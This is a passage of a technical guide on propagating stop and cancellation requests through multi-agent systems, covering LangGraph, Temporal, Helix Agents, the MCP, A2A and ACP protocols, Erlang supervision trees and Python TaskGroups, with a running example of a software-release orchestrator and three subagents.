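| Per thread, `checkpointer=True` | Yes | Yes | No, the calls' checkpoints conflict |
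| Stateless, `checkpointer=False` | No | No | Probably, as it saves no checkpoints |

The first two also require a checkpointer on the orchestrator's graph. With the default setting, B should be able to resume after a crash from the last step it completed. The test command would start over, so B would lose at most six minutes of testing. If B were stateless, it would also repeat every step before the tests.

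A developer may not be able to check how far a subagent got before deciding whether to resume the run. LangGraph can display a subagent's saved state only if it can find the subagent's graph in the orchestrator's structure. It can't find the graph when a tool function calls the subagent, which is the usual setup.

### Background subagents after a resume or a rollback

C keeps running when a program cancels the orchestrator's run, so it may finish the review before the orchestrator resumes. This causes little trouble in the release example. The orchestrator started C in an earlier step, so the last checkpoint contains C's task ID, and the model can use it to look up the result with Deep Agents' task tools.

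But starting a background subagent is itself a side effect. Suppose the stop had come after C's server accepted the task but before the orchestrator's node saved the task ID. C would be running, but the saved state would have no record of it. When the run resumed, the node would start again and create a second dependency review. A developer can guard against this by choosing an ID for the review before starting it and checking whether a task with that ID already exists.

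Rollback causes a similar problem even when the node finished normally. The task records are part of the orchestrator's state, so restoring the state from before the run removes C's record but doesn't stop C. The orchestrating model then no longer has the ID it needs to cancel C. An application should cancel the background subagents before it rolls back the run that started them.

### New messages during a run

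LangSmith Deployment also lets developers choose what happens when a user sends a new message before the previous run has finished. LangChain's *double texting* describes four strategies, which the open-source framework also lacks. The default is `enqueue`, according to LangChain's *Enqueue concurrent*.

| Strategy | The run in progress | The new message |
|---|---|---|
| `reject` | Continues | LangSmith refuses it |
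| `enqueue` | Continues to its end | Starts a new run afterwards |
| `interrupt` | Stops, and the thread keeps its progress | Starts a new run from that progress |
| `rollback` | Stops, and its progress and input disappear | Starts a new run as if the first had never happened |

LangChain's *Interrupt concurrent* tests the third strategy with a program that asks for the weather in San Francisco, waits two seconds, and asks for the weather in New York. The final history contains the first question and its search results, but the model answered only the question about New York. A user who wanted both answers would have to ask about San Francisco again, even though the model already had the information for both.

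The effect of typing "stop" during the release depends on this setting. Under `enqueue`, the model receives the message only after the whole run has ended. Under `interrupt`, the server stops A and B without calling a model, but it would do the same for any message, including "thanks, looks good so far". Under `rollback`, the server also deletes the developer's original request, so a model that receives a follow-up such as "make it version 2.1 instead" can't see what "it" refers to.

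With `interrupt`, the developer's code may also have to repair tool calls that have no results, as it may after any abort. None of the four strategies reaches C, which runs on a different thread.

### Cancellation and termination in Temporal

Temporal runs programs that have to survive crashes, such as order processing. A workflow is the code that coordinates the process, and an activity is a function it calls to do outside work. In an agent, the loop could be a workflow, and each model call or test command could be an activity. Temporal keeps an event history of what the workflow has done, so the workflow can continue after the machine running it fails.

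A user can stop a workflow by cancelling or terminating it. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* (as of November 2026) explains that a cancelled workflow receives the request and can clean up before it closes. The developer writes the cleanup code, which might delete a temporary database that the tests were using. The workflow's code can also ignore the request by catching the cancellation error and carrying on, according to a reply in *Workflow Cancellation vs Terminate* on Temporal's forum.

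Termination closes the workflow on Temporal's server immediately, without notifying the workflow's code, so it is the fallback for a stuck workflow. But it doesn't necessarily end the work. According to a reply in the forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server doesn't notify the workers, the processes that run the code, so tasks already running there continue. B's tests could therefore run for another six minutes after a termination, while a cancellation might have ended them in seconds.

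Whether the cancellation would be that quick depends on heartbeats, which are short reports that an activity sends to the server to show that it is still working. The activity runs in a worker, often on a different machine from the server, and Temporal delivers a cancellation when the activity sends a heartbeat. An activity that never sends one runs to its end. However, Temporal's *Cancellation*, a guide to the Python version, notes that local activities can learn of a cancellation without heartbeats because everything needed to handle it is in the same worker process.

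The guide's example activity sends a heartbeat every half second, and the workflow cancels it after three seconds. An activity that just started B's test command and waited for it would send no heartbeats, so the developer would have to write a loop that checks on the command every few seconds and sends a heartbeat each time. When the cancellation arrives as an error, the activity should kill the command before exiting. According to Temporal's *Long-Running Activity*, heartbeats can also carry progress information, so a retry after a crash can continue from the last report. B could record which tests had passed and skip them on the retry.

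Both kinds of stop close a Temporal workflow permanently. A separate feature, described in Temporal's *Workflow Pause*, prevents a workflow from making new progress until someone unpauses it. The feature was still in pre-release and available by invitation in Temporal's cloud service.

### What happens to child workflows

A subagent in Temporal can be a child workflow, which another workflow starts. The developer chooses for each child what should happen when the parent closes. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lists three values:

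- Terminate, the default, ends the child without cleanup.
- Request Cancel sends the child a cancellation, so it can clean up.
- Abandon leaves the child running.

If C were a child workflow, Request Cancel would let it save a partial review when the developer stopped the release. With Terminate, C's own code could not do so.

The child's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the parent was stopped or ended normally, as a reply in *Parent and child workflow close policy* explains. Under the default, C would therefore also end if the orchestrator finished the release before the review was complete. Abandon prevents that, but C then keeps running even when the developer closes the orchestrator to end everything. A developer who wants C to outlive a successful release but not a cancelled one has to choose Abandon and write code that cancels C when the orchestrator receives a cancellation. Terminating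 the orchestrator would still leave C running, because that code wouldn't run.

Cancellation can also reach a child before the parent closes. According to Temporal's *child workflows*, a workflow in the TypeScript version can group its work into cancellation scopes, and cancelling a scope cancels the child workflows inside it. The parent should wait for those children to finish cleaning up, because if it closes first, the default policy may terminate them before they finish.

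With Temporal, a developer can read in the code what happens to each subagent when its parent ends. Agent frameworks rarely make this so explicit, and with several coding assistants the developer has to find out by testing.

### Stored interrupt requests in Helix Agents

A stop request can also fail because it reaches the wrong process. Web applications often run on several servers, and a stop button's request may reach one that isn't running the agent. Version 6 of Helix Agents, an open-source framework, looked for the agent in the memory of the process that received the request, and returned an error to the user's program if the agent was elsewhere.

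Version 7 of Helix Agents writes the interrupt request to the shared storage that also holds the agent's state. Helix's *Interrupt and Resume* explains that the running loop reads the request at its next checkpoint, whichever process owns the loop. The loop then stops, discards the unfinished step and marks the run as interrupted. When a program resumes the run, Helix removes any messages saved after the last checkpoint so the repeated step doesn't leave duplicates in the history.

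The caller waits about 10 seconds for the loop to respond, then receives a timeout error. The stop request stays in storage, however, and the loop will still act on it. If an application treats the error as a failed stop and tells the user that the agent is still working, that will be true at the time, but the agent might stop a minute later. A message such as "Stop requested, waiting for the current step" would be more accurate.

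Helix passes an interrupt on to every running subagent. Each one stops at its next safe point, and the parent reports "interrupted" only after all of them have stopped. The stated target is under one second, even for deeply nested subagents. But the guide says that on several platforms the agent detects the request only at the next step boundary, and it advises developers to make long-running tools check for stop requests themselves. If B's test tool didn't check, the developer would probably get the timeout error after 10 seconds and wait up to six minutes for the interrupt to take effect.

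Helix also prevents two programs from resuming the same run at once. Resuming changes the run's status from interrupted to active in a single operation. Only one caller can complete it, and the other receives an error. Without this check, a developer who clicked "continue" twice could start two orchestrators that publish the same release.

### When to pause and when to cancel

Pausing is the better way to stop a run when the user expects to continue and the saved work took a lot of time or compute. If the developer wants to ask a colleague about the version number, pausing keeps the history and loses at most the step in progress. Pausing also makes sense before a risky action, because the run can wait at a point where nothing is half done.

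Pausing is a poor choice when the plan was wrong, because the saved history still contains that plan and a resumed model may continue with it unless the user adds a correction. Pausing also leaves resources such as B's rented database in place, whereas a cancellation in Temporal would give B's code a chance to delete it. Saved work also goes out of date. If the developer's colleagues change the software during a three-day pause, earlier test results no longer show that it works.

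The greatest risk is that something restarts a run the user meant to end. LangSmith gives a cancelled run the status "interrupted", which sounds as if the run is waiting for an answer. A recovery program that resumed every interrupted run after a server failure would also restart the ones that users had cancelled. The Claude Code fault that re-ran cancelled turns had the same result. In the *RunStatus* type of TanStack's AI library, "interrupted" means a pause that can continue and "aborted" means an explicit cancellation. Its developers warn in a code comment that the two "must never be conflated".

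Helix has a separate abort for permanent stops, and `resume()` does not work on a run that has failed this way. But a program can still call `retry()` on the failed run or go back to one of its checkpoints. Deleting the checkpoints is the surest way to prevent a restart, but it also destroys the evidence of what the run did. An application that needs to prevent a restart and keep that evidence should cancel the subagents and copy a list of the emails, payments and other outside actions to a separate log before rolling back the run.

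## How do stop requests cross between separate systems in MCP and A2A?

When a tool or subagent runs on someone else's server, a stop request has to be sent as a message in a protocol that both sides support. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent call tools on a server, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another. Both define how to cancel a single piece of work. Neither appears to require the receiver to pass the request on to any agents or tools it has called, so a stop reaches a whole chain of services only if the developers of those services have written code to pass it on.

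MCP names its revisions by date. The current revision, as of December 2026, is that of 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) lists the next as due on 30 March 2027. In the specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers can depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

### Cancelling a request in MCP

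An MCP client is the part of an agent's runtime that talks to a server. Every request it sends has an ID. To cancel one, the client can send a notification, which is a message that gets no reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {"requestId": "123", "reason": "User requested cancellation"}
}
```

The MCP specification's *Cancellation* page (2026) requires a client's cancellation notification to refer to a request that the client sent and that appears to be still in progress. The server SHOULD stop processing that request, free the associated resources and send no response. It MAY ignore the notification if the request is unknown, already finished or impossible to cancel.

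A server that stops working on a cancelled request sends no response, so the client can't tell whether the server stopped or carried on because it couldn't cancel the request. If a response arrives later, the client SHOULD ignore it.

The cancellation notification and the result can also cross in transit. Suppose the release orchestrator asks an MCP server to publish the package, and the server sends its result just as the orchestrator's runtime sends the cancellation. The server ignores the cancellation because it has already finished the request, and the runtime ignores the result because it has already cancelled the request. MCP requires both sides to handle such races gracefully, but the package is now public and the orchestrating model may not be told. A well-designed runtime would log the late result and report it to the model.

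The rule about freeing resources comes closest to requiring the server to pass the stop on. A developer could read "resources" as including a subagent the server has started, but the rules don't mention subagents, and this one is only a SHOULD.

In the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), either side could send a notification to cancel a request it had made. Now only the client can cancel work this way, and a server sends the notification only to end a stream of updates that the client has subscribed to.

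### When a dropped connection counts as a stop

The client sends this notification only to a local server that communicates through standard input and output. Over HTTP, the client instead closes the response stream, the connection that carries the server's progress reports and result. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server MUST treat the closed stream as cancellation of that request. It SHOULD stop work "as soon as practical" and MUST NOT send anything further about the request.

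The server receives no message explaining why the stream closed, so it can't distinguish a user pressing stop from a laptop losing its network connection. A timeout is another possible cause, because a client SHOULD set one for each request and cancel the request when time runs out.

A proxy that closes idle connections could therefore end a long, silent tool call without anyone having asked for a stop. This could happen to B's six-minute test if it ran on an MCP server that sent nothing during the test. The specification encourages servers to send empty comment lines on long-lived streams to prevent this.

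A lost connection was less serious under the November 2025 revision, because servers could let a client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The July revision removed that option, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A client that still wants the result MUST send the request again under a new ID. If the first attempt had already changed something, the second may change it again. The client's retry code also has to distinguish a stream that the user closed from one that broke, or it will restart work that the user cancelled.

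How a cancellation reaches the tool's own code depends on the library. In MCP's C# library, a disconnect cancels the code handling the request if the server is in stateless mode. In stateful mode, the cancellation token lasts as long as the session, so a single lost connection may not cancel anything. MCP's Ruby library never forcibly ends a tool, so long-running tools have to check a cancellation token themselves.

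### Cancelling a long-running MCP task

A server can answer a slow tool call with a task ID instead of a result, and the client then checks the task's status periodically. Chang and McCaffrey (2026) specify this in *Tasks Extension*, an optional addition to the core protocol. An experimental version in the November 2025 revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), also let a server ask a client to run a task.

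To stop a task, the client sends `tasks/cancel` with the task's ID and MUST NOT use the ordinary cancellation notification. The server MUST acknowledge the request with an empty result, but it is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status can stay `working` after the acknowledgement and can end as `completed` if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

The extension allows a client to delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking the outcome. An application that does this can't truthfully tell the user that the work has ended. An application with a stop button should keep the task ID and call `tasks/get` until the status is `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`.

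A dropped connection doesn't stop a task. The tool call ends when the server returns the task ID, so no open request is left to cancel. Chang and McCaffrey recommend that clients save task IDs so they can continue checking on the tasks after a crash.

The server alone decides whether a tool call becomes a task, and it can decide differently for each call. The client therefore needs two ways to stop a call. If it has received a task ID, it sends `tasks/cancel`. Otherwise, it closes the response stream or, with a local server, sends a cancellation notification.

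The server MUST save the task before it returns the ID, so the connection can break after the task is saved but before the client receives its ID. The client then has no ID to send in `tasks/cancel`, and it can't look the ID up because the redesign removed `tasks/list`. The server MUST treat the break as cancellation of the tool call, but the extension's cancellation rules don't specify whether this covers the new task. Tasks can have an expiry time, after which the server may discard them, but the server doesn't have to stop the work then, and the time can be unlimited.

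If a service runs several copies of the same server, a cancellation request with the correct task ID can still reach a copy that doesn't hold the task. Over HTTP, the client MUST repeat the task ID in the `Mcp-Name` header, which the service can use to route the request to the right copy. The client also has to declare in each request that it supports tasks, or the server rejects the cancellation with an error. The extension gives this error the code -32003, but the July revision of the core protocol renumbered it to -32021, so a client may need to recognise both.

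MCP has no steering message for tasks yet. A client can use `tasks/update` to answer the server's questions during a running task, but not to send a new instruction such as "skip the slow tests". Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) noted the need to steer work in progress in *The New MCP Roadmap*, and they plan to move the tasks extension into the main specification once it has matured.

### Cancelling a task in A2A

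In A2A, the caller sends a message to another agent, which can create a task with its own ID and report the task's state. In April 2026, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* listed 1.0.0 as the latest release.

To stop a task in A2A, the caller sends `CancelTask` with the task's ID. Earlier versions called this operation `tasks/cancel`, the same name that MCP uses, but the two messages aren't interchangeable. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the operation as "Cancels a task in progress" and lists the task as its return value. The caller should check the state of the returned task, because a reply doesn't necessarily mean that the cancellation succeeded.

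| State when the cancellation arrives | What the caller should expect |
|---|---|
| Submitted or working | The task, with its new state |
| Waiting for input or authorisation | The task, with its new state |
| Completed, failed, canceled or rejected | `TaskNotCancelableError` |
| No task with this ID that the caller can access | `TaskNotFoundError` |

A successful cancellation ends in the state "canceled" in A2A and "cancelled" in MCP. A program that compares status names across the two protocols has to allow for both spellings.

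Neither `TaskNotFoundError` nor `TaskNotCancelableError` proves that the work has stopped. `TaskNotFoundError` can mean that the caller has no access to a task that is still running. `TaskNotCancelableError` (code -32002) typically means that the task has already ended, according to RubyDoc.info's reference for a Ruby library for an earlier A2A version. But an implementation listed in Glama's *cancel task* returned this error for every cancel request because its developer had not written code to cancel tasks. After this error, the caller should fetch the task and check its state.

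A2A can run over several kinds of connection, and A2A Protocol requires each one, with a MUST, to translate errors into its own format while "preserving semantic meaning". This rule governs how an agent reports a refusal to stop, but doesn't require the agent to stop.

To stop a task in A2A, an application has to send `CancelTask`. Closing the connection doesn't cancel the task, because the task exists independently of the stream that reports on it. A caller that loses the stream can subscribe to the task again.

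The cancellation also identifies only one task. If the receiving agent has given work to others, the caller usually can't cancel that work itself. A2A is meant for agents that are "potentially opaque" to each other, so the caller may not know which tools or agents the receiver uses. Only the receiver has the task IDs for the delegated work, so only the receiver can pass the stop on, and A2A's definition of the operation includes no instruction to do so.

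| | MCP request over HTTP | MCP task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the caller asks for a stop | Closes the response stream | `tasks/cancel` | `CancelTask` |
| Does the receiver reply? | No | Yes, with an empty acknowledgement | Yes, with the task or an error |
| Does the receiver have to stop? | It SHOULD | No | No, it can refuse |
| Does a dropped connection count as a stop? | Yes | No | No |
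| Does the receiver have to pass the stop on? | No | No | Apparently not |

### The Agent Client Protocol's cancel message

The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to agents, and its draft cancel message, `$/cancel_request`, gives the caller more information than MCP's notification does. The receiver must still answer the original request, either with a valid response, such as partial results, or with the error -32800, "Request Cancelled". The caller can wait for this answer before telling the user that the request is over. An agent that cancels a request on its own, for example because the model has reached its context limit, must report the same error code. To end a whole prompt turn, the editor sends a separate message, `session/cancel`. The -32800 error covers one request, so it doesn't show whether any subagents the agent started have also stopped.

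### A stop across three services

Suppose subagent C, which reviews outside code for the release, has called a security scanner on a third server. The orchestrator reaches C over A2A, and C reaches the scanner over MCP. The scan has 20 minutes left when the developer presses stop. If everything works, the services exchange these messages:

| | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | C | `SendMessage` with the review request |
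| 2 | C | Orchestrator | Task `review-7`, working |
| 3 | C | Scanner | `tools/call` for the scan |
| 4 | Scanner | C | Task `scan-31`, `working` |
| | | | *The developer presses stop* |
| 5 | Orchestrator | C | `CancelTask` for `review-7` |
| 6 | C | Scanner | `tasks/cancel` for `scan-31` |
| 7 | Scanner | C | Empty acknowledgement |
| 8 | C | Scanner | `tasks/get` for `scan-31` |
| 9 | Scanner | C | `scan-31`, `cancelled` |
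| 10 | C | Orchestrator | `review-7`, canceled |

Messages 5 and 6 look like this, leaving out the version and capability details that every MCP request carries:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 41, "method": "CancelTask",
 "params": {"id": "review-7"}}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 13, "method": "tasks/cancel",
 "params": {"taskId": "scan-31"}}
```

Neither protocol requires message 6, so whoever builds C has to add it. If C skips it, C can stop its own loop and send message 10 immediately. The orchestrator then shows the developer that the review has stopped, while the scanner works for another 20 minutes. No service has broken a rule, and the state of `review-7` is accurate, though it doesn't cover the scanner.

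The chain can also break before message 5. In the "Stop All" incident that core-be analysed, the button never sent an A2A cancellation.

After message 5, C's runtime should either cancel the scan before ending C's loop or store the ID `scan-31` outside the loop's memory. If the runtime ends the loop first and the ID existed only in that memory, nothing can write message 6.

A developer could easily mistake message 7 for message 9, but message 7 acknowledges only that the scanner received the request. C has to keep checking whether the scan has ended, and with the five-second interval in Chang and McCaffrey's example, it could detect the end up to five seconds late.

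If the scanner never stops, C shouldn't wait for 20 minutes, but it shouldn't report a clean stop either. A2A has no separate state for a cancelled task whose tools are still running, so C would have to say that the scanner is still running in the message that accompanies the task's state.

### What the LangChain answer leaves to the developer

sudokpr asked about almost exactly this set-up on LangChain's forum, in *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*. A supervisor agent calls a subagent, which calls another subagent. Each runs as an independent service with several copies, and they communicate over HTTP and A2A. When a user clicks "cancel" during a streamed response, the stop should reach the deepest agent that is working.

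The reply suggested LangGraph's call for cancelling a run and the `on_disconnect="cancel"` setting. Both require LangChain's server product and act on a single run on one server. The reply didn't explain how to send a stop request from the first service to the third.

The disconnect setting could carry a stop down the chain. The user's program closes its connection, which cancels the supervisor's run. If that closes the supervisor's connection to the subagent, and the subagent's server has the same setting, the subagent's run ends too, and so on down. This requires every service to keep a connection open to the next one for as long as the work lasts. The stop would not get past an A2A link, because an A2A task continues after a disconnect. A brief network failure would also cancel all three runs.

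A more reliable design sends an explicit cancellation at each level. Each service saves the address and task ID of everything it starts, in storage that all its copies can read. When it receives a cancellation, it does roughly this:

```python
async def on_cancel(task_id):
    await store.mark_stopping(task_id)
    for child in await store.children(task_id):
        await child.request_cancel()
    await stop_own_loop(task_id)
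    return await wait_for_children(task_id, timeout=10)
```

The first line prevents the agent from starting new work while the service stops existing work, if the code that starts children checks the mark. Because the list is in shared storage, any copy of the service can handle the cancellation. `request_cancel()` must send each child the right message, such as `CancelTask` for an A2A agent or `tasks/cancel` for an MCP task, and should retry if the network fails. The last line returns the children that haven't confirmed a stop within 10 seconds, so the service can report them to its caller.

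A call that is still waiting for a task ID has no entry in that list. The service has to close that call's connection separately, and even then a child that had just created a task could keep running. A developer who controls the child service can prevent this by choosing the ID in advance, as with background subagents in LangGraph.

sudokpr also asked about pub/sub, in which a program publishes a message on a shared channel and every subscribed service receives it. If all three services attach the same ID to the work they do for one user request, a single message with that ID can stop them all without passing from one to the next. MCP's July revision documents how requests can carry trace IDs, which monitoring tools use to follow a request across services, and a developer could use those for this purpose. But a service that is restarting may miss the message, so the stop should also go into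 storage where the service can find it later. The method also works only for services that subscribe to the channel. If another company runs the scanner, C still has to send it `tasks/cancel`.

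## What would agents gain from Erlang's linked processes and supervisors?

An agent runtime built on Erlang's supervisors could keep a list of every subagent it had started, set a time limit for stopping each one, and confirm the stop only after all of them had ended. Many of the products described so far lack at least one of these features. But the guarantees cover only Erlang's own processes, so a developer would still have to write code to stop B's test command, A's model and C's server.

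*Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003) traces Erlang to research that began in 1981 at Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. Its engineers assumed that large programs would always contain errors, and looked for ways to keep a telephone system working when part of its software failed.

### Links, exit signals and monitors

An Erlang program consists of many processes, each much lighter than an operating-system process. They share no memory and affect each other only by sending messages and other signals. Armstrong wanted two processes on one machine to be as independent as if they ran on separate machines, so that a fault in one couldn't damage the other's data.

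A program can link two processes. When one of them ends, Erlang sends the other an exit signal that includes the reason. According to Erlang/OTP's *Processes*, a chapter of the language's manual, the effect depends on that reason and on the receiving process:

- If the reason is `normal`, meaning that the first process finished its work, the second carries on.
- Any other reason ends the second process too, which in turn sends exit signals along its own links.
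- A process can "trap" exit signals. It then receives them as ordinary messages and can clean up before it exits, or ignore them.
- A direct call to `exit(Pid, kill)` ends a process even if it traps exits.

A stop can therefore pass down a chain of linked agents without any code to forward it. But links alone don't guarantee that every agent stops. If the orchestrator finishes normally, the subagents linked to it keep running. And `kill` is unconditional only for the process it targets. Processes linked to that process receive the reason `killed`, which they can trap.

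An exit signal can stop an Erlang process in the middle of a calculation, even if the process's code never checks for it. Python can raise its cancellation error only where a task is waiting. An Erlang process that traps exits loses this advantage, because the signal goes to the end of its message queue, much as a typed "stop" does in a busy agent. Since version 28 of OTP, the set of libraries that comes with Erlang, a process can have exit messages placed ahead of ordinary ones, though according to Erlang/OTP, programs should very seldom need this.

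Erlang can also create a process and link it in one operation, so the child never runs without a link. LangGraph has such a gap, because a stop can arrive after a background subagent starts but before the orchestrator has saved its task ID.

When an Erlang process ends, each process monitoring it receives a `DOWN` message with the reason but is otherwise unaffected. A program that displays agents on screen could use monitors so that closing the display didn't stop the agents. If it started monitoring a subagent that had already ended, it would get a `DOWN` message immediately. But Cursor's panel has shown subagents as still running hours after they finished.

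### How a supervisor shuts down its children

A supervisor is a process that starts, monitors and stops other processes, called its children. A child can be a worker, which does the actual work, or another supervisor, so a large program forms a tree. Erlang/OTP's *supervisor behaviour* (stdlib 8.0.4) specifies that a supervisor starts its children in the order of a list and stops them in reverse, so a child that depends on an earlier one stops before it.

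The developer gives each child a `shutdown` setting:

| Setting | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| `brutal_kill` | Kills the child at once |
| A number of milliseconds | Sends an exit signal with the reason `shutdown`, waits that long, then kills the child |
| `infinity` | Sends the same signal and waits until the child ends |

Erlang/OTP's *Supervision Principles*, from older documentation, gives the protocol as code. With a time limit, it amounts to this:

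```erlang
stop_child(Child, Limit) ->
    exit(Child, shutdown),
    receive
        {'EXIT', Child, shutdown} -> stopped
    after Limit ->
        exit(Child, kill)
    end.
```

Eino can also escalate after a timeout, but the developer has to set one, whereas an Erlang worker gets a 5-second timeout by default.

A child supervisor has a default shutdown limit of `infinity` because it has to stop its own children first. A shorter limit can leave those children orphaned because the supervisor may unlink them and then be killed before it stops them, according to the Erlang/OTP documentation.

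### Stopping the release with a supervision tree

The release example could have this tree, with a time limit for each process:

```text
release_sup
├── subagent_sup       no limit
│   ├── C              10 seconds
│   ├── A              25 seconds
│   └── B              5 seconds
└── orchestrator       1 second
```

The dependency review runs on another server, so C in this tree is a small local process that holds the review's task ID and can cancel the review. A, B and C trap exits so they can clean up.

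`release_sup` starts `subagent_sup` before the orchestrator, so it stops the orchestrator first. The orchestrating model therefore can't replace subagents while they are shutting down, as it could when a user kills all background subagents with Claude Code's shortcut.

When the developer presses stop, code outside the tree calls `supervisor:stop(release_sup)`, a function added in OTP 29. Suppose the test command ignores a request to exit and C's server takes two seconds to confirm the cancellation:

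| Seconds after the stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The orchestrator receives `shutdown` and ends. `subagent_sup` then signals B, which asks the test command to exit. |
| 3 | B kills the test command and its child processes, then exits. `subagent_sup` signals A, which keeps writing. |
| 20 | A saves the release notes to a file and exits. `subagent_sup` signals C, which asks the other server to cancel the review. |
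| 22 | The server confirms that the review has stopped. C exits, both supervisors exit, and `supervisor:stop` returns `ok`. |

A has to save the notes itself because the orchestrator that was waiting for them is no longer running. If A had still been writing at 28 seconds, `subagent_sup` would have killed it.

The review ran for 20 seconds longer than necessary because the supervisor stops its children one at a time. If every process used its full limit, the stop would take

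$$1 + 5 + 25 + 10 = 41\ \text{s}$$

Stopping twenty subagents with the default limit could take 100 seconds. A `simple_one_for_one` supervisor would be faster for large groups because it signals all its children at once. The children have to run the same code and share one time limit, which is possible if every subagent is the same program with a different task. With a shared limit of 25 seconds, the stop in the example would take 20 seconds, and the request to cancel the review would go out almost immediately.

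The developer can also stop only B, with `supervisor:terminate_child`, while A and C continue. The orchestrator would need a monitor on B to learn that B had ended and give the model a substitute result instead of waiting for a report. `subagent_sup` handles no other requests until B has stopped, so a request to stop A as well could wait up to 5 seconds.

A relayed stop can cause a deadlock in this design. If the orchestrating model had a tool that called `supervisor:stop` from the orchestrator's own process, the orchestrator and the supervisor would wait for each other. If the orchestrator traps exits, the deadlock lasts until its time limit expires, according to Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a guide to supervisors. To avoid this, the tool should pass the request to a process outside the supervision tree.

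### Why a killed process can come back

A supervisor's main purpose is to keep its children alive. The developer gives each child a restart type, which determines what happens after the child ends:

| Restart type | The child finishes normally | Someone kills the child directly |
|---|---|---|
| `permanent` (default) | The supervisor restarts it | The supervisor restarts it |
| `transient` | It stays stopped | The supervisor restarts it |
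| `temporary` | It stays stopped | It stays stopped |

The default, permanent, suits a telephone service that should always be available, but not an agent with a task to finish. If A were permanent, its supervisor would restart it after it wrote the release notes and exited, and A would start writing them again.

Killing a permanent B directly could also stop A and C. By default, a supervisor allows one restart in any 5 seconds. If the developer killed B, saw it return and killed it again within that time, `subagent_sup` would stop all its children and then itself. `release_sup` might restart `subagent_sup`, but any subagents the orchestrator had added at runtime would be lost. The developer would lose A's release notes and C's review while trying to stop B's tests.

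A request to stop B for good has to go through the supervisor. `terminate_child` stops the process but keeps its specification, the record the supervisor would use to start B again. `delete_child` removes that record, but if B is on the supervisor's original list, it still comes back when the supervisor itself restarts. Subagents are therefore best added while the program runs, with the type `temporary`, so that the supervisor deletes the record as soon as a subagent ends. Similarly handling a deliberate stop as a crash could explain the Claude Code fault that re-ran cancelled turns.

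The supervisor's restart strategy determines whether one child's failure affects the others. Suppose A fails, and all three subagents have a restart type that allows a restart:

- `one_for_one`, the default, restarts only A.
- `one_for_all` stops B and C, then restarts all three.
- `rest_for_one` stops B, which started after A, then restarts A and B. C keeps running.

The three subagents in the example don't use each other's results, so `one_for_one` is the sensible choice. If B had been checking A's notes against the software, `rest_for_one` would make more sense.

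Restarting an agent can also be expensive because it may repeat many model calls. Restart limits multiply across levels of supervisors. In an example from Erlang/OTP, a top supervisor and the one below it each allow 10 restarts, so a child that keeps crashing restarts 100 times. Armstrong proposed that when a system can't perform a task, it should attempt a simpler one. This may work better for agents than repeating the same instructions. For example, if C's full review kept failing, the runtime could have C just list the dependencies.

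### When the orchestrator finishes first

A supervisor can also shut down its whole group when a particular child finishes. The developer marks the orchestrator as `significant`, gives it the type `transient`, and sets `auto_shutdown` to `any_significant` on `release_sup`. When the orchestrator finishes normally, `release_sup` stops the remaining subagents and then itself. Without these settings, C would continue its review. As with Temporal's child policies, the developer can see in the code whether C outlives the orchestrator.

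The automatic shutdown applies only when a significant child ends by itself. If a user stops only the orchestrator with `terminate_child`, A, B and C would keep running, so a stop button has to stop `release_sup` instead.

### Structured concurrency in Python

Structured concurrency offers a related guarantee within one program: a block of code that starts tasks can't finish while any of them is still running. Trio, a Python library, calls such a block a nursery. Python's own `asyncio` library has had an equivalent, `TaskGroup`, since Python 3.11. In outline, a release could look like this:

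```python
async def run_release(history):
    async with asyncio.TaskGroup() as subagents:
        await run_orchestrator(history, subagents)
```

The orchestrator starts each subagent as a task in the group. If a program cancels `run_release`, Python cancels the orchestrator and every subagent in the group, then waits for them to end. If the orchestrator finishes normally, the block waits for C to finish its review. The runtime no longer needs a separate list of background subagents.

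Python's `TaskGroup` is easier to add to an existing program than a supervision tree, but it gives weaker control over a subagent that won't stop. It has no time limit after which it kills a task, so if a subagent catches the cancellation error and keeps running, the whole block has to wait for it. Trio is stricter because it raises the error again each time the task waits for something.

Both libraries also cancel the rest of the group when one task fails. If A raised an error while formatting the release notes, B's tests would be cancelled. A runtime can prevent this by catching ordinary errors inside each subagent and returning them to the orchestrator as results.

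### Work outside an Erlang process

Erlang communicates with outside programs through ports. A port has a controlling process, which can send the program data or close the port. Closing it cuts the connection, but the program can keep running if it doesn't detect the closure. In the trace above, the tests ended because B's cleanup code killed them. If `subagent_sup` had killed B before that code finished, the tests could have kept running as an orphaned process.

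A separate process that monitors B could act as a backup. It would receive a `DOWN` message even if B were killed, and could then end the test command. It has to start before B so that the supervisor stops it after B.

Some Erlang programs also call native code, written in a language such as C. According to Erlang/OTP, if an exit signal arrives while a process is running certain long-running native functions, Erlang treats the process as exiting but can't force the native code to stop, so well-written native code checks whether its process has ended.

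Ending A's process can close its connection to the model, but the model company's software decides whether to stop generating text.

A network failure makes Erlang's reports less reliable too. Suppose C were an Erlang process on the other server, linked to `subagent_sup`. If the connection failed, the supervisor would receive an exit signal with the reason `noconnection`, even though C might still be running. Unless C's restart type were `temporary`, the supervisor would start a second review. The first should end once C's server detects the lost connection, unless C traps exits, but both would be running until then.

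A stop signal can also get lost on the way to another server. Armstrong assumes that messages between processes may never arrive, and says the sender can be sure only if the receiver sends a confirmation. In the trace, C waits for this confirmation before it exits. If none came within 10 seconds, `subagent_sup` would kill the local C process, and `supervisor:stop` could still return `ok` while the review continued. The application would need to record separately that the cancellation was unconfirmed.

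Agents also lack much of the isolation that makes restarting an Erlang process safe. They often edit the same files, and a replacement agent starts with fresh memory while its predecessor's half-finished edits remain in those files. Erlang's time limits and ordered shutdown are therefore easier to reuse for agents than its automatic restarts.

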